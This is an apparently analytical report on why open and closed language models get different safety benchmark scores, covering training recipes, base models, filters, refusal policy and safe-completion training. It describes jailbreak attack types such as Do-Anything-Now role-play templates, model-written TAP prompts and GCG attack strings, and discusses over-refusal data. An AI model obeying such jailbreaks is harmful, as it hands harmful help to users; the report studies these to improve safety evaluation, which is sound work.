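| Spread across recipes | 10.3 | 30.4 | 21.0 | |

### Same recipe, different base

The Tülu 3 row is nearly flat. Only the 2.8-point rise from 8B to 70B is too large for sampling error to explain. More than three quarters of that rise came from two jailbreak tests, WildJailbreakTest (up 7.4) and Do-Anything-Now (up 5.7), while the XSTest score fell slightly. This fits the idea that a stronger base model is better at recognising disguised harm.

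Model size affected math much more than safety. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same data, the 70B model scored 53.7 on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 31.5 for the 8B model, but their safety scores were 94.4 and 93.1. With the team's older data mix, Tülu 2, the safety scores were lower but still close, at 70.7 for 8B and 68.8 for 70B. What a model learns about refusing at this stage seems to depend mostly on its training examples.

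But the recipe was not quite the same at each size. The team used lower learning rates for the larger models and a different mix of preference data for each size. At 405B it changed more:

- It doubled the SFT batch size from 128 to 256 examples. With the same data and two passes through it, that means about 7,300 updates to the model instead of 14,700.
- It dropped grade-school mathematics and instruction-following from the reinforcement learning stage, leaving only the MATH training problems.
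- It ran that stage for just 75 steps, fewer than for the smaller models, and stopped early because it ran out of computing budget.

None of these changes was aimed at safety, but the 405B model's safety score developed differently. It was only 87.7 after SFT, about 6 points below the smaller models, and then fell just 1.0 point in the later stages, while the 8B model lost 7.6 and the 70B model 6.1. The similar final scores are therefore partly a coincidence, because the 405B model's lower start and smaller loss roughly cancelled out. The lower start might come from the halved number of SFT updates or from the larger base model, and no run tests the two separately.

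Ai2 used roughly the same recipe on its own bases for all four OLMo 2 models, and their scores differ by up to 7.4 points. The 7B model scored highest and the 32B model lowest, so the strength of the base doesn't explain that spread.

Training runs also vary by chance. Lambert and colleagues repeated SFT for the 70B model with three random seeds and kept the best run. The average of all twelve development scores ranged from 70.0 to 72.6 across the seeds. They did not publish safety scores by seed, but a gap of 2 or 3 points between single runs is weak evidence of a real difference.

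### Same base, different recipe

On the 70B base, the three recipes differ by 30.4 points. Hermes 3 refused only 54.7% of HarmBench's plain harmful requests and 26.7% of the Do-Anything-Now prompts, compared with 97.8% and 67.7% for Tülu 3. Yet Hermes 3 scored 89.3 on XSTest, higher than Llama Instruct's 87.1. That score requires refusing at least three quarters of the unsafe XSTest prompts, so Hermes 3 could evidently recognise many harmful requests. Perhaps Nous Research wanted a model that refuses less.

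A fourth model, Nvidia's Nemotron 70B, shows how much a model's safety scores can change with further training. Nvidia started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, so Meta's safety training was already in place. Nemotron's average was 69.0, 7.5 points below its parent's. It did slightly better than its parent on HarmBench and XSTest, but its refusal rate on Do-Anything-Now fell from 80.0% to 36.3%.

The 8B SFT-only models that Lambert and colleagues compared are even further apart. All of them start from Llama 3.0 or 3.1, but their scores range from 43.5 (RLHFlow SFT V2) to 93.1 (Tülu 3).

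So the recipe matters much more than the base, at least for these models. At 70B, this conclusion holds even without Hermes 3, because Tülu 3 leads Llama Instruct by 11.8 points. At 405B, it depends on Hermes 3, because Tülu 3 and Llama Instruct are level.

The table also shows that we can't simply subtract the effect of the base, because that effect depends on the recipe. Going from Hermes 3 70B to Tülu 3 405B adds 28.8 points. If we change the recipe first, the recipe adds 30.4 points and the larger base then takes away 1.6. If we change the base first, the base adds 7.9 points and the recipe then adds 20.9. A correction worked out on one recipe, such as "add three points for a weaker base", could therefore be badly wrong for another.

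### Why does Tülu 3's lead over Meta vanish at 405B?

Tülu 3 leads Llama Instruct by 10.3 points at 8B and 11.8 at 70B, but trails by 0.1 at 405B. Most of the change comes from Meta's Llama Instruct, which gained 10.3 points between 70B and 405B, while Tülu 3 lost 1.6.

A stronger base may help a recipe that leaves a lot of room for improvement. Hermes 3 also gained 7.9 points at this step, which supports this explanation, and Tülu 3 had less to gain.

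Base strength can't be the whole explanation, though, because Llama Instruct's safety average rose by only 1.3 points from 8B to 70B. Its MATH score rose by 13.9 points at the same step, more than the 10.2 it gained from 70B to 405B. The safety gain came entirely from Do-Anything-Now, where its refusal rate went from 45.0% to 80.0%. On each of the other five tests, the 70B model did worse than the 8B model, by 5.4 points on average.

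The other explanation is that Meta trained its largest model differently, for example with more safety data. The recipe is private, so we can't check. The flat step followed by a steep one fits a change in training better than an effect of size, but Hermes 3 also rises, so both probably played a part.

Tülu 3's weaker SFT stage at 405B made little difference. If the 405B model had matched the 70B version's final score of 88.3, it would have led Llama Instruct by only 1.5 points.

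### Do more capable models score higher on safety?

Three recipes on three bases is a small sample. Another approach is to check across many models whether the more capable ones are also safer. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this for dozens of safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing*. They were worried that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

Their method has three steps:

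1. Test every model on 12 capability benchmarks, covering things like mathematics, knowledge and common sense. Put the results in a table $B$ with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and rescale each column to mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Find the first principal component of the table, $PC_1$. This is the weighting of the benchmarks along which the models differ most. Model $i$'s capability score is the weighted sum $(B \cdot PC_1)_i$. For chat models (those with post-training), this one number captures 70.8% of the variation in the whole table.
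3. Rank the models by capability score and again by safety score, and compute Spearman's correlation between the rankings.

If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of models, then without ties the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The correlation is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.675 between pairs of capability benchmarks, and they treat anything below 0.4 as low.

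The main analysis covers 26 open-weight chat models, and a separate one covers 27 open-weight base models. The table gives the correlations with capability for the tests closest to refusal, jailbreak resistance and over-refusal. A negative number means that more capable models did worse.

| Test | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests (HarmBench) | −0.66 | −0.18 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −0.79 | −0.31 |
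| Jailbreaks that another language model wrote and refined (TAP) | −0.79 | −0.43 |
| Attack strings computed from a model's gradients (GCG) | −0.62 | −0.28 |
| False refusals in CybersecEval 2, a security test suite | −0.44 | −0.25 |

The base-model column comes closest to comparing models with the recipe held fixed, because none of these models has had post-training. The more capable models were clearly more likely to give harmful answers. This makes sense because the test counts harmful answers, and a weak model often fails to produce anything usable.

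The correlations for chat models are much closer to zero. With 26 models, a correlation weaker than about ±0.39 could plausibly be due to chance, and only the one for TAP is stronger. So post-training seems to remove most of the link between capability and harmful answers, which agrees with Tülu 3's nearly flat row.

The evidence is weakest for over-refusal. Ren and colleagues did not include XSTest, and the false-refusal result covers only security requests. If the false-refusal score is the share of harmless requests answered, the more capable chat models refused slightly more of them, but the result of −0.25 could easily be chance.

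These correlations are limited evidence about the gap for two reasons. First, they compare rankings, so they don't measure how many points a stronger base adds to a safety score. If safety rose by only a tenth of a point with each step up the capability ranking, the correlation would still be 1. Second, the chat models were trained with different recipes, which can also affect safety. Mixtral 8x22B, from the French company Mistral, had the highest capability score. If Mistral put little effort into safety, as the low average of its Ministral 8B in Ai2's tests suggests, its models would lower the correlation regardless of the base's effect.

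### Results that point the other way

Ai2's own tests suggest that more capable models tend to score higher on safety. Lambert and colleagues published all twelve development scores for 14 finished assistants, three of them closed. If we use the average of the eleven non-safety scores as a simple stand-in for the capability score, its rank correlation with the six-test safety average is about 0.56. That is just above 0.54, roughly the level at which a correlation across 14 models is unlikely to arise by chance.

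Ai2's result may differ from Ren and colleagues' partly because Ai2 counts refusals, which rewards a model for understanding a disguised request well enough to decline it. The models Ai2 tested are also newer, and companies may put more safety work into their larger models.

Even so, capability explains only part of the safety scores. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and Claude 3.5 Haiku have almost the same average on the other eleven tests (73.9 and 73.8), but Haiku leads by 15.3 points on safety.

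*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) also contradicts Ren and colleagues on direct harmful requests. Among small models, those with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, were much better at refusing them. Results for disguised requests were mixed. The SimpleAdaptive attack succeeded more often on larger models, and models trained on more text were no better at resisting Crescendo, which spreads a request over several turns.

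These results suggest that capability helps a model refuse openly harmful requests, while its effect on disguised ones varies with the attack. But openly harmful requests account for little of the gap with the best closed models, because Tülu 3 already refuses nearly all of them.

### What does this do to comparisons with closed models?

A weak base model was probably not the main reason that Tülu 3 trailed the best closed models on safety in 2024. Tülu 3 70B scored lower than Haiku on safety but slightly higher on average across the eleven other tests (75.1 against 73.8), and Tülu 3 405B nearly matched GPT-4o on other skills.

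However, this comparison matches the finished models, not their bases. Some of a model's skill comes from post-training, and the Tülu 3 team had tuned its models to these tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that capability gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training. It is therefore getting harder to separate the effect of a strong base from that of good post-training, even for someone who could see inside a closed model.

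Tülu 3 also had the advantage of starting from Meta's base models. A fully open developer has to train its own, usually at a smaller scale. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and the largest model in the first Apertus release has 70 billion, while the largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion.

It is hard to say how far this leaves fully open models behind the closed frontier. Ren and colleagues found that GPT-4o was clearly more capable than every open-weight model they tested, but that was in 2024. Ai2's results for Olmo 3 don't include any closed models.

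A raw comparison of Olmo 3 with a 2026 closed model would therefore mix the difference in recipe with a difference in base strength that is probably large and has not been measured. We also can't be sure which way the difference in base strength affects the score. A stronger base probably makes the closed model look safer on a test that counts refusals, but it could make the model look less safe on a test that counts harmful answers. The 2.8 points that Tülu 3 gained from 8B to 70B are nearly as large as Haiku's lead, and Llama Instruct's 11.6-point spread is far larger.

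Lambert and colleagues have already trained Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B base model on the Tülu 3 SFT data, but they reported only its mathematics scores. An inexpensive experiment would be to run the safety tests on that model and on a version that had also gone through the later training stages. This would show what the public recipe achieves on another company's base. Alibaba's own assistant, built on the same base, averages 75.0 on those tests, so the experiment would also compare a private recipe with a public one while holding the base fixed.

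## How much of the gap comes from filters and refusal policy around the model?

A fully open model and a closed one could get different safety scores even if they had the same base model and training recipe. This is because testers usually run an open model's weights without any added filters but use a closed model through its developer's service, which includes them. Developers also disagree about which requests a model should refuse, so a lower score on a test that counts refusals may reflect a more permissive policy rather than weaker safety training.

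Filters mostly make closed models look safer than their training alone would. Policy can push the score in either direction.

### What a service adds to the model

Four layers can change what a tester sees:

- A system prompt is text that the developer places before the user's message. It changes what the model itself writes, for example by telling it how to respond to users in distress.
- An input filter is a classifier that reads the request and can block it before the model answers. A block on a harmful request looks like a refusal, and a block on a harmless one looks like over-refusal.
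- An output filter reads the answer and can stop it, so a model that has started to give harmful help can still pass the test.
- Account-level checks exempt some verified users from the filters and flag other accounts for investigation. They matter little when a tester sends each prompt once, but they could stop an attacker who needs hundreds of tries.

OpenAI's (2025) system card for o3-mini, a small reasoning model, lists refusal training and moderation models for "the most egregious content" as safeguards from earlier models. Such narrow moderation would probably affect few prompts in an ordinary benchmark. OpenAI also warns that scores in production may vary with the system prompt and other factors. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed blocking safeguards and monitoring alongside model alignment and sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment).

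Some filters now do much more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a two-stage filter for cyberattacks. A probe that reads the model's internal activations screens all traffic and sends whatever it flags to a separate language model. Their combined verdicts determine whether the filter blocks the conversation. Anthropic trained this classifier on harmful exchanges and on attacks that its automated red-teamers generated.

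A service can also switch models when it flags a request. If safeguards flag a request to Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 answers it instead. Anthropic says this happens in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that it tuned the safeguards conservatively, so they sometimes flag harmless requests. A benchmark full of harmful requests would presumably trigger the switch far more often.

### How far can a filter move a score?

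*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) counts a jailbreak as successful only if it gets past both filters and produces a harmful answer. Suppose the bare model answers a share $h$ of harmful prompts harmfully. The input filter blocks a fraction $a$ of those, and the output filter catches a fraction $c$ of the rest. The service then gives harmful answers to a share

$$h(1-a)(1-c)$$

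As an illustration, if $h = 10\%$ and each filter catches half, the result is 2.5%. The same weights would look 7.5 points safer behind the service than on a tester's own machine, a difference more than twice Claude 3.5 Haiku's 3.5-point lead over Tülu 3 70B. A filter's catch rate on ordinary harmful prompts probably overstates $a$ and $c$, since a disguised prompt that gets past the model may well get past the filter too.

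The 2024 gap was small enough for a simple filter to close. Tülu 3 70B needed 63 more refusals on Do-Anything-Now to match Haiku's average. A filter could have supplied them by blocking 65% of the prompts the model failed to refuse there, as long as it blocked nothing harmless in the other tests. The templates are public, so a filter could easily recognise them. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether a filter like this contributed to Haiku's score.

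The measured refusal rate also depends on how the tester's code counts blocked prompts. For example, a service might block 20 of 100 harmful prompts with an error message, while the model refuses 70 and answers 10 harmfully. Counting the blocks as refusals gives a refusal rate of 90%. Dropping the blocked prompts gives 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. Treating their empty replies as failures to refuse gives 70%. If testers don't report how they handle blocks, readers can't tell which rate they are seeing, and the rates in this example differ by up to 20 points.

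### Telling a filter's block from a refusal

The data a service returns with its answer is the best evidence of whether a filter or the model refused. Some services flag blocked answers in that data, return an error instead of text, or name the model that replied. Saebo and colleagues separated filter blocks from model refusals in their security test, so this is possible for at least some services.

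Without such data, the wording of a refusal can help show whether it came from a filter or the model. A filter tends to return the same fixed message every time, while a model's own refusal usually mentions the request. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 often explains why a request is a problem instead of flatly declining. An answer that breaks off suggests an output filter. These clues don't help when another model answers instead, because its refusal reads like any other.

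Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program allows a cleaner test because it removes some blocks for approved security professionals. A tester could send the same prompts from an exempt account and an ordinary one. Since the model is the same, the difference would come from the filters. This would work only for cyber requests and testers Anthropic approves.

### Scores with and without the service's layers

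Anthropic tested Opus 5 on harmful and benign requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, with its production filters turned off. It reported results for two configurations. One used the API, the interface for software developers, without a system prompt. The other used a near-final version of the system prompt for claude.ai, its consumer app. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmless response (higher is better) and the percentage of benign requests that the model refused (lower is better).

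| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34 | 98.54 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65 | 99.20 | 0.59 | 1.54 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94 | 98.51 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46 | 98.79 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

On claude.ai, the share of harmful answers was 51% to 76% lower than on the API, and every model refused slightly more benign requests. The configuration mattered more than the choice of model. The four models were within 1.1 points of each other on the API, but each gained 1.3 to 2.6 points on claude.ai, and Sonnet 5 went from third place to first.

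The difference was larger in longer conversations about child safety, where a simulated user gradually steers the model towards harm. Opus 5 behaved appropriately in 86% of these conversations on the API and 99% on claude.ai. The other three models did so in 88% or 89% on the API and 96% on claude.ai.

The system prompt may not account for all of this difference, because the API figures for Opus 5 average runs with and without extended reasoning ("thinking"), while the model always uses it on claude.ai. But Anthropic credits the safety instructions in the prompt, and it has used prompts to fix problems before. When it found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had regressed in conversations about suicide and self-harm, it largely dealt with this by updating the claude.ai system prompt while it worked on training fixes for later models.

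A safety gap caused by a system prompt is weak evidence of withheld know-how. Anthropic publishes system prompts in its documentation, so a tester could run Olmo 3 with one and see how much it helps.

The table does not show the effect of the filters, because they were off in both configurations. The best evidence on filters comes from two different tests of Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports on the model's behaviour as a coding and computer-use agent, also without the production safeguards. Of the models Anthropic evaluated, Opus 5.5 helped most often with benign and dual-use (useful for defence or attack) security tasks and refused malicious requests least often. In Saebo and colleagues' test, which went through the service, it refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit. The tasks differ, and the lowest refusal rate in Anthropic's comparison may still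 be high. Even so, the filters seem to account for most of the strictness in the second test, which on its own would make Opus 5.5 look like one of the strictest models available.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of the same model, with extra safeguards on Fable 5.1 that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. The previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had nearly identical harmless-response rates with the filters off (96.94% and 97.09%). If an outside test finds Fable much stricter than Mythos, the difference can't come from their training.

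Safeguards can also hide a difference between models. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of its cyber evaluations when tested without safeguards, but about equal when tested with them.

### Refusal policy is a choice

Anthropic's filter on Fable 5 blocked requests to find vulnerabilities in source code, but its filter on Opus 5 allows them. Both filters block requests to find vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers. A benchmark that counted vulnerability searches as harmful would rate Opus 5 as less safe, although Anthropic made this change on purpose.

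A filter can also fail to match the policy it is meant to enforce. Opus 5.5 has the same cyber policy as Opus 5, but Anthropic temporarily gave Opus 5.5 a wider safety margin while working to reduce false positives. This may explain why it refused many of the analysis requests in Saebo and colleagues' test.

Refusal policy can substantially change even the six-test safety average. A quarter of the HarmBench prompts in Ai2's tests are copyright requests. A developer that chose to answer all of them could score at most 75 on HarmBench, which would lower its average by 4.2 points, more than Haiku's lead over Tülu 3 70B. Tülu 3 8B's lead over Qwen 2.5 7B on HarmBench may reflect such a choice by Qwen's developer.

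In the o3-mini card, o1 and o3-mini refuse at different rates but seem equally safe. Red-teamers sent the same queries to GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini and rated which answers were safer. o1 refused 63.5% of the queries and o3-mini 56%, but o3-mini won only 51.9% of its comparisons against o1 when the red-teamers rated their own conversations, and about 50% when others rated them. GPT-4o refused 34.2% and lost to o3-mini in 73% to 83% of comparisons, so the model that refused much less was also rated less safe. OpenAI adds that not all of the queries needed a refusal.

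### Safe completions

OpenAI has since moved away from treating refusal as the goal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's method for GPT-5 and argues that refusal training teaches a model to judge the user's intent, which is easy to disguise. For example, when a user asked how to ignite a firework composition from a distance, o3 gave full technical details if the request was phrased as an engineering problem but refused to give them if the wording sounded more suspicious. GPT-5 withheld the figures even when the request sounded neutral. It pointed to safety standards and licensed supervision, and offered a checklist of questions for suppliers.

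The training has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, a reasoning model reads the written safety policy and answers each prompt in one of three ways: a direct answer, a safe completion that stays general, or a refusal that suggests alternatives. OpenAI trains the new model on these answers without showing it the policy text. In reinforcement learning, two reward models score each answer from 0 to 1, one for safety ($s$) and one for helpfulness ($h$), and the reward is

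$$r = h \cdot s$$

Detailed harmful instructions get no reward, because $s = 0$. A flat refusal is safe but gets little reward, because $h$ is low. A refusal that offers useful alternatives can get a high reward, since the helpfulness score also counts indirect help.

OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour at the same time. The old rule was to refuse requests that sought, or closely resembled, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new rule depends on whether the answer would meaningfully help someone do harm. GPT-5 is therefore allowed to give a broad overview of how car thieves work, which the old policy required models to refuse.

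Yuan and colleagues compared safe completions with refusal training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, using an automated grader to score safety. Their controlled comparison used two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on benign and malicious ones, though it did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with illicit acts. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways. GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer on dual-use requests and 10 points safer on malicious ones.

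Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: chosen as more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: answers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: chosen as more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The controlled pair is the better evidence, and it shows a large gain in helpfulness at roughly equal safety. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy, so their ratings don't depend on whether they agree with it. But OpenAI ran the study itself, using prompts that outsiders don't have.

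### How a refusal judge misreads these answers

A judge that can only label an answer as refusal or compliance has no good label for a safe completion. The table shows how two kinds of judge would score four possible answers to a harmful request.

| Answer | Judge that looks for refusal | Judge that looks for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | Pass | Pass |
| Refusal with safe alternatives | Pass or fail | Pass |
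| General overview without usable detail | Fail | Pass |
| Working instructions | Fail | Fail |

The second row is uncertain even under WildGuard, because GPT-5's answer to the firework question partly redirects the user, which WildGuard counts as refusal, and partly helps after refusing, which it counts as compliance.

Counting refusals instead of harmless responses could reverse a ranking. Suppose a closed model refuses 80% of harmful prompts, gives safe overviews for 17% and harmful answers for 3%, while an open model refuses 90% and answers 10% harmfully. The open model scores higher on refusals, 90% to 80%, but the closed model scores higher on harmless responses, 97% to 90%. Most of Ai2's six tests count refusals, so they may understate the safety of GPT-5 and similar models.

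On harmless prompts, a judge may count a partly helpful answer as over-refusal. OpenAI's tests for o3-mini scored unsafe answers and over-refusal separately, which solves part of the problem, but OpenAI's own policy defined what was unsafe. According to Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic raised a broader concern in November 2026 that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real situations.

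### What a fair comparison would need

A tester can put the open model behind a filter or take the filters off the closed one.

The first option is practical because open filters exist. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) covers gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that label text according to a written policy. A tester could write one policy and use the filter to apply it to any open model.

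OpenAI also compared these models with Safety Reasoner, the classifier it uses internally. On an internal test, where an answer counted only if it was right for every policy at once, the larger open model scored 46.3% and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. Their F1 scores were closer on two public datasets, at 82.9 and 82.8 on the first and 79.3 and 81.3 on the second. This is a rare direct measurement of what a closed developer keeps back, though of a filter rather than an assistant. OpenAI notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, so an open filter would probably be weakest in areas like cybersecurity, where companies train specialised ones.

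The filter and the judge should be different models. If WildGuard did both jobs, it would block exactly the answers it would later mark as harmful. The score would then be nearly perfect no matter how many harmful answers WildGuard missed.

Taking the filters off the closed model is the better test of safety training because it compares one set of weights with another, but it needs the developer's cooperation. The tester would also have to give both models the same system prompt, or none, and use a judge that scores harm and helpfulness separately under a single written policy.

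For real-world misuse, though, the usual comparison of bare open weights with a filtered service is reasonable. Anyone who downloads Olmo 3 can run it without a filter, while users of a closed model can't turn its filters off. That comparison measures how much protection each release provides, but not how much of it comes from training. Anthropic already tests its models with the filters off, so it could run Olmo 3 on the same prompts with the same judge for little extra work.

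## Which withheld ingredient matters: data, reward models or infrastructure?

Because the Tülu 3 recipe is public, anyone can remove one ingredient, retrain the model and see what changes. These experiments show which ingredients affect the safety score and which have public substitutes, but not how good OpenAI's or Anthropic's versions are.

In the experiments published so far, changing the data has affected the safety score most. The one public comparison that used a reward model was too limited to show what such models can add. Infrastructure seems to matter mainly because it limits how much a team can try.

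### How much does the safety data do?

When Lambert and colleagues left the safety data, 12% of the examples, out of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the 8B model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7. That drop is about five times Claude 3.5 Haiku's lead over the finished 70B model. The 8B model's eleven other scores fell by only 0.6 points on average.

The model's score of 74.7 is still close to those of Meta's and Alibaba's finished assistants of similar size (75.2 and 75.0). It had therefore learned a fair amount about refusing from data that nobody collected for that purpose. It probably learned some of this from WildChat, whose conversations include GPT-4's answers to real users, and some from pretraining.

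The same set of experiments shows that other training data can lower the safety score:

| Data removed from the 8B fine-tuning mix | Six-test safety average |
|---|---|
| None | 93.1 |
| Mathematics | 93.5 |
| Synthetic prompts written for specific skills | 93.9 |
| WildChat | 95.2 |
| Safety | 74.7 |

Only the WildChat and safety results are clearly larger than sampling error. Dilution of the safety prompts doesn't explain the WildChat result. Removing the mathematics data, about a third of the mix, raised the share of safety prompts from 12% to 18% but hardly changed the score. Removing WildChat raised that share by only about one percentage point, but the score rose by 2.1 points. Perhaps ordinary conversations, in which the assistant nearly always does what the user wants, teach a general habit of compliance that mathematics problems don't.

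### What has to be in the mix?

The composition of the safety data matters as much as its presence. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* introduced WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 prompts with answers that pairs harmful requests with harmless lookalikes, in both plain wording and jailbreak style. Leaving out the lookalikes made one model refuse 54.4% of benign jailbreak-style prompts. Training on either plain or jailbreak-style requests also helped against the other kind, but the models trained on both were the most robust.

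A closed developer's best source for such data is presumably its own users, some of whom try jailbreaks every day. The public substitute is two released chat logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. WildTeaming took the conversations in these logs that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, and kept the 16,854 prompts that got a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. The researchers identified 35 jailbreak tactics by hand in about 200 of these prompts, then used GPT-4 to find more in the rest. Merging duplicates left 5,688 distinct tactics.

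These prompts used an average of 6.3 tactics each, compared with about 1.9 for prompts from three older public safety datasets. Mining real conversations therefore improved public safety data a great deal, and a company with far more conversations could probably go further. How much further is unknown, since new tactics presumably become rarer as the collection grows.

### How much did GPT-4o contribute?

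Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 50,000 WildGuardMix answers, which make up 45% of the 110,983 safety examples. Some of the prompts also came from GPT models.

GPT-4o was also used to rate answers for preference tuning, where it is easy to replace. Lambert and colleagues had five models rate the same answers to 10,000 prompts, then trained a model on each set of ratings. The trained models' average safety scores ranged from 61.6 to 62.8, with 62.7 for GPT-4o's ratings and 62.8 for those of Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download.

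They didn't run the same test on the answers, which probably matter more. An answer shows the model being trained which requests to refuse and how to word a refusal, whereas a rating only selects one of several answers. To test the answers, one could have a fully open model rewrite those in WildGuardMix, then train a model on each version. If the scores matched, the recipe would depend little on GPT-4o. Replacing GPT-4o with another company's open-weight model would be a weaker test, because that model also learned to refuse from private data.

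### Why do the later stages lose safety?

The 70B model's fall from 94.4 after SFT to 88.3 at the end of training is very uneven across the six tests:

| Test | 70B after SFT | 70B after preference tuning | 70B final | 8B after SFT | 8B after preference tuning | 8B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.9 | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 |
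| XSTest | 91.1 | 94.9 | 92.4 | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 88.6 | 86.3 | 86.2 | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 95.3 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 93.7 | 69.0 | 67.7 | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 |

For the 70B model, Do-Anything-Now accounts for about 70% of the net fall, and nearly all of that drop happened during preference tuning. The model still refused plain harmful requests almost every time. Its XSTest score rose slightly, which suggests that it was also refusing fewer harmless prompts, so some of the loosening was an improvement.

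One possible explanation is how GPT-4o's ratings became preference pairs. GPT-4o rated each answer for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not for harmlessness. The answer with the highest mean rating became the preferred one, and the rejected one was picked at random from those with lower means. In an invented example, a refusal of a disguised harmful request gets 1, 1, 5 and 5, and an answer that complies gets 5, 5, 4 and 4. The means are 3 and 4.5, so training would push the model towards complying. In practice, GPT-4o may well have marked down some harmful answers anyway.

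Do-Anything-Now templates may be especially effective after this kind of training because they are mostly instructions to play a character that ignores its rules, often with detailed demands about format. Much of the preference data rewards following instructions exactly. By our count, three datasets for this purpose make up 35% of the 8B preference mix but only 23% of the 70B mix. The 70B model still lost more on Do-Anything-Now at this stage (24.7 points against 18.6 for the 8B), so these datasets can't be the whole explanation.

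Choosing the mix by its average across all twelve development scores also put little weight on safety. One candidate that included CoCoNot prompts averaged 61.17, against 62.27 for the best candidate, though the two differed in other ways. The final mix has no separate safety set, so its safety prompts probably come from the SFT prompts it reuses.

During RLVR, the 8B model lost another 7.7 points on Do-Anything-Now, while the 70B model lost only 1.3. The 70B run used a lower learning rate, and the model barely moved from its starting point. The size of the drop at this stage probably depends on how far training moves the model.

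Going back to the safer SFT checkpoint would not solve the problem, because few users would choose it. The later stages raised the 70B model's average across all twelve tests from 72.6 to 76.2, including a rise from 53.7 to 63.0 on competition mathematics and from 26.3 to 49.8 on the chat test AlpacaEval.

### Would a safety reward in the last stage help?

In RLVR, both the reward, which a program computes, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model depend only on the model's answers to mathematics problems and checkable instructions. Neither changes if the model becomes more willing to follow a jailbreak, so RLVR does not correct the change.

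A developer could add safety prompts to this stage and, for those prompts only, replace the program's check with a score $s(x,y)$ that is 1 for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and 0 otherwise. A model that started to comply with jailbreaks would then lose reward. The harmless prompts are needed because a model trained only on harmful ones would get the full reward by refusing everything. With equal numbers of both, refusing everything would get only half the reward.

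A program can't check a refusal the way it checks a sum, so $s$ has to come from a judge model. WildGuard was public and could have filled this role in 2024. But a model trained on its scores would also learn its mistakes, and the six-test average would be a poor measure of the result because WildGuard also judges those tests.

Tülu 3 did not include such an experiment. Olmo 3.1 32B Think's safety scores rose after a longer reinforcement learning run, so reinforcement learning at least doesn't have to reduce safety, although Ettinger and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the increase.

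### What did Tülu 3's reward model show?

Lambert and colleagues compared DPO with reinforcement learning against a reward model, using the same prompts for both. The reward-model runs had slightly lower averages and took 14 times as much machine time (56 machine-hours compared with 4).

The result is weak evidence of how good reward models can be, because the team trained only one and did not tune it. An earlier experiment on a different dataset shows how much tuning matters. The starting model averaged 55.7. Six settings of the DPO variant that the team later adopted gave averages from 46.8 to 57.3, and only two beat the starting model. The team tried just two settings with a reward model, which gave 54.5 and 55.5. If the team had tried only two settings of the DPO variant, it could easily have looked like a failure too.

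A more basic limitation for safety is that the reward model and the DPO model learned from the same kind of preference pairs. If those pairs favoured answers that comply with a jailbreak, both methods would train the model to comply. The team also reported only an average over all skills, so we don't know which method kept more of the refusals.

A closed developer can train a reward model just for safety, using response pairs that experts labelled under a written policy, and combine it with other reward models. The nearest public evidence of the effect is OpenAI's test of safe completions, which multiplied a safety score by a helpfulness score and mostly made answers more helpful. That study changed the fine-tuning data as well as the reward, so it can't isolate the reward model's effect.

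Open judges are now good enough that a fully open project could try this experiment. In OpenAI's own tests, for example, its downloadable gpt-oss-safeguard performed nearly as well as its private classifier. Until someone runs the experiment with safety scores at every stage, reward models will remain the ingredient whose value is hardest to estimate from outside.

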